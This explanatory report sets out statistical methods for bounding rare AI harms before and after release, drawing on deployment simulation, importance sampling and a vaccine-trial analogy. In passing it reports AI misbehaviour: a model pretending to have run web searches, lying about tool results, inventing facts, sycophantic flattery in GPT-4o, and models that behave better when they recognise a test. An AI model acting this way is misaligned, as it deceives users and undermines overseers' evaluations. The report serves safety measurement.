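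In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) registered in advance the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a certain rate in real ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. To account for missed cases, they assumed that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and allowed a 5% chance of missing one or more of them.

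Dividing the 5% equally among ten types allows each a 0.5% chance of being missed. A type is missed if it appears fewer than ten times, which has a 0.5% chance when the expected count is 20. The sample held about 700,000 items, so the corresponding rate is 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. The rule of three would have given 0.43 in 100,000, nearly seven times lower.

Most of the increase comes from needing ten appearances:

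| Appearances needed | Average needed, one failure type | Average needed, up to ten types | Detectable rate in 700,000 items, up to ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.8 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 2.9 in 100,000 |

The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, but a type just below the threshold could still appear in about 86,000 of the 3 billion conversations that the public holds each month in the example. In a limited release to 10,000 users, the same standard gives a threshold of 20 users, or 1 in 500. A developer who quotes 3/n for "no new kinds of failure" assumes that the audit recognises every new failure the first time it appears.

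The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a type that appears ten times. If auditors recognised only half of the cases, the threshold would double to 5.7 in 100,000. The evidence for this assumption comes from a single behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release, but they call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common. In GPT-5.4's traffic it occurred about 35 times in 100,000 responses, 12 times the original threshold.

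### Clustered exposures

Thirty conversations with one person carry less information than one conversation with each of thirty people, because one person tends to return to the same topics and phrase requests similarly. The *intraclass correlation* (r) measures how alike the results within a group are. For a rare harm, it is roughly the chance that another conversation with the same user is harmful, given that one was.

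The *design effect* turns r into a correction. For groups of m exposures each, it is

1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent exposures that would be about as informative. With 30 conversations per user and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300,000 conversations in the example count as about 77,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 to 3.9 in 100,000 conversations. If r is 1, the design effect is 30 and each user's 30 conversations count as one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same approach to test questions that come in groups.

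Kaur warns that the design effect is only approximate for rare events, because it describes how clustering widens the spread of an average, while the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no harms at all. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group. In the example, it gives a bound of 2.2 in 100,000 conversations. The design effect makes the correction too large here, but by either method a bound of 1 in 100,000 is too low.

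The number of groups matters even after using the effective sample size. Anglin simulated about 30 texts from each of 20 people, with r near 0.1. One type of 95% interval contained the true value only 93.0% of the time when it used the effective sample size, and 94.7% when it was also adjusted for the small number of people. A release to 20 companies is therefore a small test even if their staff hold a million conversations.

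Counting user-months, as in the main example, removes the clustering within each user, but users can also be clustered with one another. If the 10,000 users are 50 employees at each of 200 firms and r between colleagues is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, which raises the bound from 3 to about 10 in 10,000 user-months.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. It reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases about half of the responses went wrong. These figures give a rate per prompt, but estimating how often users would encounter harm requires a rate per response. Readers also lack the information they need when a report gives the number of conversations but not the number of users or organisations.

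A design effect based on users cannot correct for a flaw that all of them share. Everyone in the cohort uses the same model, so a single trigger, such as an update to a popular software library, could make thousands of agents delete files on the same day. A month without the trigger provides almost no evidence about this kind of failure, however many users there are, because the independent unit is the month. After one clean month, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of such an event in any given month, and after 12 clean months the bound is still 22%. Such failures call for tests that create the trigger on purpose.

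### Cohorts unlike the public

Early users are often volunteers or professionals, and many releases admit only adults or start in one language. Kaur points out that finding no harm in one population puts no limit on the harm rate in another unless something links the two.

The safest link is to compare each group's share of the public with its share of the cohort. In the example, suppose that 95% of the cohort uses the model for office work and 5% for personal advice, while the public is split evenly. If all the harm falls on people seeking personal advice, the cohort contains only 500 users who could reveal it. Their bound is 3/500, or 60 in 10,000. Since they make up half of the public, the bound for the public is 30 in 10,000, ten times the uncorrected figure. In general,

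bound for the public = (3/n) × the largest ratio of public share to cohort share

This correction multiplies with the one for missed harms. If monitoring also detects only 20% of accidents, the bound becomes 150 in 10,000, or 1 user in 67 each month. If a group is missing from the cohort, as children are in an adults-only release, the ratio is infinite and the clean result gives no bound for the public as a whole.

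A split like the one in the example appears in real data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones, so a cohort of programmers would have shown few cases.

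Developers' own traffic data also has gaps. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the Codex programming tool, conversations with file attachments and software that calls the models directly, so their threshold does not cover those uses. They also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who agreed to publication in return for free access in 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

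Recruiting to quotas solves much of this without enlarging the cohort. But quotas cannot bring in people the developer deliberately excludes, and screening applicants for bad intent excludes the users who would misuse the system. If a report cites "10,000 early users" without describing who they were or what they did, readers cannot calculate the ratio.

### Harms slower than the trial

The same formula covers harms missed because they take longer to appear than the release lasts, with s replaced by the share of eventual cases that would have appeared by the end of the release.

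Suppose a harm begins when someone starts using the model and becomes visible six months later on average, with delays following an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long). About 15% of the eventual cases would appear within 30 days. If all 10,000 users started on the first day and no cases appeared that month, the upper bound on the eventual rate would be about 20 in 10,000 users. If they joined evenly over the month, the average follow-up would be 15 days, about 8% of the eventual cases would have appeared, and the bound would be 38 in 10,000.

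The correction therefore needs a guess about the delay, and for a new kind of harm there may be little evidence to base it on. It is better to follow the cohort for longer, including people who stop using the model, since some may have stopped because of the harm. A developer who multiplies users by days without stating how long each person was followed is treating a slow harm as if it were immediate.

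Monitoring can also miss slow harms if it examines too little text at once. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several, because a later request can look harmless by itself. OpenAI began giving its model short notes on earlier warning signs. In tests that spread these signs over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time lacks those earlier signs. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could see only single transcripts, so they mainly measured the potential for harm.

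### GPT-4o: a common harm that the tests did not measure

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of why its checks did not stop the release.

OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. It does not say how many, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a thousandth would have been 500,000 people. The problem was also common enough to become clear within two days of the full release, so the arithmetic of rare events suggests that the test was big enough to detect it.

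The test, however, measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which version users preferred and how they used the model. The users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

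In the formula, sensitivity to this harm was close to zero, so no number of users would have produced a useful bound. Harmful responses may even have received better ratings, since people often enjoy flattery. Sharma and colleagues later found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices received more thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI also suspects that the update's training contributed to the fault by adding a reward based on the same kind of ratings, which would make them a poor way to detect it.

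The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would give direct feedback. Their own descriptions of what bothers them could reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure, but as volunteers they would probably be less representative of the public than the users in an ordinary A/B test.

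## Size the test for harms that also happen without AI

The example so far has assumed that its severe accident never happens to people who do not use the model, so a single case would show that the model can cause it. But suicide, psychosis, fraud losses and medical errors all happened before chatbots existed, and a large enough cohort will include some cases even if the model is harmless. The *background rate* is how often the same harm happens to comparable people who do not use the model. If it is well above zero, one case proves little, and the developer has to find out whether the harm is more common among users.

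### When one case is enough

FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, makes this distinction for medicines. Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, is so rare that essentially no cases are expected in any feasible trial. A well-documented case with no likely alternative explanation is therefore a warning even without a comparison group. Sudden death among heart patients is common enough that only a comparison group can reveal an increase.

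Some AI accidents can be traced to the AI in each individual case. An agent that erases a clinic's records usually leaves a log of the commands it ran, which shows the cause, so the rule of three applies even though clinics also lose records in other ways. If a chatbot user dies by suicide, the transcripts may show that the model responded badly, but they can't show whether the person would have lived without using the chatbot.

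When a harm also happens without AI, recording no cases can be a reason to suspect the monitoring. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives the US suicide rate as 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people in 2022, or about 1.2 per 100,000 a month. A cohort of 300,000 people that resembled the US population would average 3.5 suicides a month even if the model were harmless, and the chance of a month with none would be only 3%.

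### The two-group formula

To find out whether the rate has risen, a developer can compare n people who use the model with n similar people who do not. Call the background rate p₀ and the rate among users p₁. The observed difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which a harmless model would produce, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. Detection power is now the probability that the comparison reveals a real increase. For 80% power the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

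n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding.

Suppose a harm affects 1 person in 10,000 a month without AI, and the model doubles that rate. Then p₀ is 0.0001, p₁ is 0.0002, and the bracket is almost exactly 0.0003. Dividing it by 0.0001² gives 30,000, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 235,000 people in each group, or 470,000 in total. If the model added the same number of cases but the harm had no other cause, 30,000 users would give a 95% chance of seeing a case. The background rate raises the number of people needed from 30,000 to 470,000, even though the larger test has only 80% power.

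Smaller increases take far more people:

| Increase over a background of 1 in 10,000 | People in each group | Average cases without the model | Average cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 million | 1,650 | 1,810 |
| 50% | 785,000 | 78 | 118 |
| Doubling | 235,000 | 24 | 47 |
| Tripling | 78,000 | 8 | 24 |

Detecting a doubling of any rare harm requires a comparison group large enough to have about 24 cases. If national statistics gave the exact background rate for people like those in the cohort, the developer would not need the comparison group, and about 110,000 users would be enough. Such statistics seldom exist, because early users differ from the population in age, health and many other ways.

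Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, worked through the same problem for drug side effects. Proving that a drug causes a reaction in 1 patient in 1,000 takes 7,905 patients per group if the reaction has no other cause. If 5 patients in 1,000 would have the reaction anyway, the drug raises the rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, and proving it takes 87,851 per group. The formula above gives 86,000, slightly fewer because Beasley and Tamura used a slightly stricter statistical test.

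Failing to find an increase in harm doesn't show that there is none. To claim there is no increase, a developer must choose the largest increase that would be acceptable and collect enough data to rule it out. If the model really has no effect, ruling out a 30% increase over a background rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 228,000 people per group, and ruling out a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 rate takes about 327,000.

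### National suicide rates and the example

At the US rate, about 0.12 deaths by suicide would be expected in a month among the 10,000 users in the example, for reasons unrelated to the model. The chance of at least one is 11%. If the model doubled the rate, the chance would be 21%, so there would still most likely be no deaths. Exactly one death would be only 1.8 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one.

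Detecting a doubling of the harm's rate within a month would take about 2 million people in each group. With 10,000 users and an equally large comparison group, it would take almost 17 years.

After general release, there are enough users to detect an increase, but a comparison group is harder to find. Among 100 million users at the US rate, about 1,180 would die by suicide each month without any contribution from the model, and a 10% increase would add about 118. According to the formula, detecting that increase takes 139 million user-months in each group, which a popular model accumulates within weeks. But by then nearly everyone who wants access has it, so the obvious remaining comparison is with suicide rates before the release.

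Background rates change over time, which makes that comparison unreliable. The United States opened a national crisis line, 988, in July 2022. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide afterwards, against 39,901 expected from earlier trends. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* cautions that the hotline alone may not explain the fall. ChatGPT appeared four months after the hotline, so a before-and-after comparison could credit chatbots with an 11% improvement they did not cause, or hide a harm of the same size. Background rates can also rise. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, cites British health service figures showing that common mental health conditions rose from 15.5% of people aged 16 to 64 in 1993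 to 22.6% in 2024, and most of that period came before chatbots.

### Estimates of crises among chatbot users

In October 2025 OpenAI published initial estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

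The categories overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. At these rates, in a cohort of 10,000 ordinary ChatGPT users, about 15 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and about 7 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) later reported over 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new shares, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion in September. If the shares had not changed, about 1.5 million people a week would now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

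To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign, had outside mental health experts review them, and measured how often conversations in real traffic met them. It accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms can make up much of the count, as explained in the section on missed reports. OpenAI says later estimates may not be directly comparable with these.

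These figures count people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but not how many of them would have been in crisis without it, so they can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* also reports survey data in which 5.2% of US adults had serious thoughts of suicide in a year. OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week and is based on what people typed. Still, if each of those adults had such thoughts in only one week, the weekly rate would be 0.1%, and it would be higher if the thoughts recurred. So 0.15% is not obviously more than the rate users would have without ChatGPT.

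OpenAI similarly writes that distress exists in every society and that a growing user base will include some people in distress. That explains why the count is above zero, but it doesn't rule out that the model adds to the count. OpenAI also estimated that its latest update cut undesirable responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. That estimate covers only what the model wrote, and users' later health could have changed by more, by less or not at all.

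Collections of case reports also lack a denominator, so they cannot give a rate of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users, relatives and others, 32.4% of which mentioned earlier mental illness. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 36 cases in 71 news articles and concluded that such reports cannot establish cause. These collections are more useful for deciding what to measure and for how long. Among the 64 accounts in the first collection that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, which suggests that a 30-day release could be too short. Follow-up studies could provide the missing rates, but *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found none that had tracked how chatbot use affects young people's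 suicide risk over time.

A limited release can detect a doubling in explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though not a doubling in deaths. If 0.15% of users show these signs in a week with the old model, about 15,700 users on each model would reveal a doubling with the new one within a week. But a model that makes people more willing to talk about their distress would raise the count without harming anyone, so an increase would be a reason to read the conversations before drawing a conclusion.

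### The rotavirus vaccines

Vaccine makers have run trials large enough to look for a rare harm that also happens without the vaccine, and their experience shows how demanding this is. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, after trials showed 70% to 90% protection against severe disease.

According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the RotaShield trials were not designed to assess intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. A few vaccinated infants developed it, but the excess was small enough to be chance. The vaccine's leaflet listed it as a possible side effect, and advisers recommended monitoring. Less than a year after the launch, the authorities suspended vaccination because of 15 reports of the condition. A national study then confirmed an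 increased risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, estimated about 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

Heyse and colleagues, who include staff of the manufacturer Merck, note that the safety record of most new vaccines rests on 5,000 to 10,000 people. Even 10,000 vaccinated infants would have had only one extra case on average. At the background rate they used, 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year, an average of 1.4 cases would have occurred anyway over the roughly 100 days in which three doses might cause harm. No statistical method can reliably distinguish an average of 2.4 cases from an average of 1.4.

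Most cases after RotaShield came within a week of a dose, which made the harm easier to find. Over a year, 1 extra case per 10,000 infants is a 20% increase over the background rate, and detecting it takes about 860,000 infants per group. In a single week the background rate is about 1 in 100,000, so if all the extra cases fell in that week, the rate would be about 11 times normal and roughly 90,000 infants per group would be enough. An AI developer can use the same method for harms that follow quickly from use, for example by counting only the fraudulent payments that users make within an hour of a conversation. The method does not help with harms that build up over months.

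Merck's trial of its own vaccine, RotaTeq, enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and took four years. A random half received the vaccine and the rest a placebo, and neither the families nor the investigators knew which. Staff telephoned or visited each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and lost contact with fewer than 0.1% of the infants. A committee that did not know who had been vaccinated confirmed each case of intussusception. A separate board then learned which group the infant was in and decided whether the trial should continue.

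The first of the trial's two criteria for success was that the vaccinated group must never have significantly more cases than the placebo group. The board checked this after every case, so even a harmless vaccine had several chances to fail. In simulations, the trial stopped 6% of the time for a vaccine with no added risk and 85% to 91% of the time for one with RotaShield's pattern of risk.

The second criterion, applied at the end of the trial, required the upper 95% limit on the relative risk (the rate among vaccinated infants divided by the rate in the placebo group) to be 10 or less. The limit had to be this loose because the planners expected only 8 cases among the first 60,000 infants. With 8 cases, the trial would pass if they were split evenly but not if 5 were in the vaccinated group and 3 in the placebo group. The results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the criterion,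 so Merck enrolled 10,000 more. The trial then passed, with similar rates in both groups.

Seventy thousand infants and four years were enough to exclude a tenfold increase and probably to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not to exclude a small risk. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that RotaTeq and the other successor vaccine, Rotarix, each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants, and that neither trial found an association. Later monitoring did find one, and *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* puts the extra risk at 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 infants for both vaccines. At that rate, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had about half an extra case on average. To detect an extra risk of 2 in 100,000 over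 the same follow-up period, a trial would need nearly 6 million infants in each group. The World Health Organization still recommends both vaccines because their benefits are far larger than this risk.

The delay also did harm. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that it took eight more years of research after RotaShield was withdrawn before new vaccines were licensed. The same trade-off applies to an AI model that gives medical advice to people who have no doctor, though its benefits are usually much less well measured than a vaccine's.

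### A randomly chosen group kept off the model

Choosing at random who gets access would make the groups with and without it alike, on average, in age, earlier illness and everything else. Both would also live through the same season and changes in public services. A difference larger than chance would explain would come from access to the model, and nobody would have to judge the cause of any single case. The comparison would also account for harms the model prevents, which case reports leave out.

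A limited release makes it easier to arrange a comparison group without access. If 20,000 people apply for 10,000 places, the developer can draw lots and ask both groups to report their outcomes. Groups of that size have 80% power to find a doubling only if the harm affects at least 1 person in 425 a month without the model. Serious distress reported in surveys is that common, and money lost to fraud may be, but suicide and most other severe harms are rarer. Enlarging only the group without access exposes nobody to the model, but the benefit is limited. However large that group is, finding a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 background rate still takes more than 100,000 users.

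The people without access may also use a rival chatbot. If half of them do, and it raises the risk as much as the new model does, the gap between the groups halves, and finding a doubled 1-in-10,000 rate takes about 1.1 million people in each group instead of 235,000. Outcomes are also hard to measure, because people who don't use the model leave no conversations for the developer to monitor. The comparison therefore depends on surveys or on health and death records, which require consent and careful protection. Few developers could match Merck's follow-up, and they can't hide from users whether they have a new chatbot.

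The main ethical objection is that withholding a model may hurt the people it would have helped. Stokel-Walker asks what would happen if the chatbots were turned off, given that demand for mental health services in Britain has risen by 21% since 2016. Similarly, under FDA guidance, a trial can't ethically give some patients only a placebo if an established treatment saves lives. The objection is strong once people rely on a model, but weak before general release, when most people have no access anyway and a lottery only changes who goes first. People who join an AI trial designed to look for a particular harm should also be told what it is, just as US advisers asked for clearer consent forms before Merck's trial so that parents would understand the suspected risk.

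Giving the comparison group the developer's previous model avoids most of these problems, because both groups have a chatbot and their conversations can be monitored in the same way. But this comparison can only show whether the new model is worse than the old one. If both models raise the rate of psychosis by the same amount, the comparison won't detect the increase.

A developer can also build the comparison into a staged release. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* describes ROTAVAC, an Indian vaccine whose trials before licensing were too small to assess the bowel condition. Researchers checked for it during the rollout in three states and found no increased risk within 21 days of a dose. An AI developer could go further and choose at random who joins at each stage, so that people still waiting serve as the comparison group for those already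 admitted. The comparison ends when the last group gains access, so detecting a harm that takes six months to appear would require some people to wait at least that long.

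## Estimate rare failure rates before release by simulation and extrapolation

The methods described so far detect harms only after they reach users. Before release, a developer can run the new model privately, where nobody acts on its answers, and estimate how often it misbehaves. Deployment simulation replays old conversations through the new model. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in the test, then corrects the estimate for this. Extrapolation uses the riskiest of a few hundred queries to predict how risky the worst of many thousands would be. Researchers are also trying to calculate failure rates from a model's internal workings, but so far only for very simple networks.

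### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues, whose threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour appears in the section on missed reports, developed the method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
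4. Have an AI grader look for each known kind. The share of replies that show it is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

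Basing simulations on real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from OpenAI's conventional evaluations as tests.

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, runs the new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared it with deployment simulation on harmful content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included,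 deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The percentages make the gap of five cases look more impressive than it is, because three of the five concern extremist content. None of the four models produced any on the challenging prompts, so the method that relies on those prompts could forecast only "no change", which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10.

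Forecasts of the actual rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
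| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, the pretended web searches mentioned earlier, was 21 times as common as forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of 3. Chance cannot explain the forecast's error, because the roughly 200,000 conversations it was based on should have contained about 70 cases at the real rate and seem to have contained about 3.

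The results did not support the preregistered main hypothesis, that the simulation's forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes between releases. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, against a threshold of 0.05). Compared with the no-change assumption, it did worst on inventing facts and calculator hacking, and best on lying about tools. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, so it helps most when something changes, but a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change.

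The forecasts beat Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Part of the problem was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this.

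Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second model make up the result of each command and a third model try to tell simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the simulation fooled the third model 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only network services.

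Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million replays are unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance is about 10%, no better than the chance that the 10,000-user release records the accident in the example. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The accident in the example occurs in 1 conversation in 3 million, so a 95% chance of seeing it would take 9 million replays. Those replays would require only computing time, whereas the 10,000 users would need two and a half years to hold as many conversations.

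### Importance sampling

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small, openly available models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%.

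Sampling 10,000 answers per question is expensive, and it still misses rarer failures. Importance sampling draws the answers from a less safe version of the model, which fails far more often, and then corrects for the difference. A judge, usually another AI model, marks each answer x with H(x) = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test writes exactly that answer, and Q(x) the probability that the less safe version does. Both are easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

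failure rate ≈ (1/k) × sum of [P(x) / Q(x)] × H(x)

The ratio P/Q is the answer's weight. A harmful answer that the less safe version gives a thousand times as often as the tested model counts as only a thousandth of a failure. Suppose that only two harmful answers to a question are possible, and that the developer draws 500 answers from the less safe version:

| Answer | Probability in the tested model | Probability in the less safe version | Weight | Average number in 500 answers |
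|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.009% | 15% | 0.0006 | 75 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002 | 25 |
| Any harmless answer | 99.99% | 80% | not needed, since H = 0 | 400 |

The estimate is (75 × 0.0006 + 25 × 0.0002) / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the tested model's true failure rate. Five hundred answers from the tested model itself would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

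In this simple case, direct sampling would need about 1.1 million answers to match the precision of those 500. Real models can give an enormous number of different harmful answers with very uneven weights, so the reduction is much smaller. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The advantage was largest for the rarest behaviours.

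The method goes wrong when the less safe version fails in different ways from the tested model. Suppose the tested model also gives a harmful answer C with a probability of 0.01%, and the less safe version gives it equally often. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. In 95% of runs, C does not appear among the 500 answers and the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000. In the other 5%, it appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000 or more. Although the estimate is correct on average, it is wrong in practically every run. The developer would see no warning in a typical run, because the 500 answers contain plenty of harmful examples and look like a thorough test.

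The published checks also cover only moderately rare failures. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per question and excluded questions where none of those samples was harmful. This comparison supports the method only for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling could not confirm.

That very low figure was for the model Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The researchers had another model reword each question in 25 ways without trying to trick the tested model. One rewording raised Phi-4's estimated failure rate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to the public, who will phrase the same request in many ways. Angell and colleagues also note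 that the judge can be wrong, that the method needs access to the model's weights (which only the developer has for most leading models), and that they tested only single questions on models that do not reason at length before answering.

Newer methods don't need the less safe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals and shift computation towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. In methods of this type, copies of a half-written answer share its statistical weight, so the copies do not inflate the estimate.

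*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead breaks a rare failure into a series of levels. If 1 input in 10 reaches the first level, and 1 in 10 at each level reaches the next, seven levels give a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, and each step is common enough to measure. Errors also multiply: if the estimate for every step is 20% too low, the estimated failure rate is almost five times too low. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

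### Extrapolation from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for one query. A developer also needs to estimate the risk from the many untested queries, because a few may be much riskier than the rest.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour in one attempt. A query that has never produced it may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n future queries from a test of m queries:

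1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
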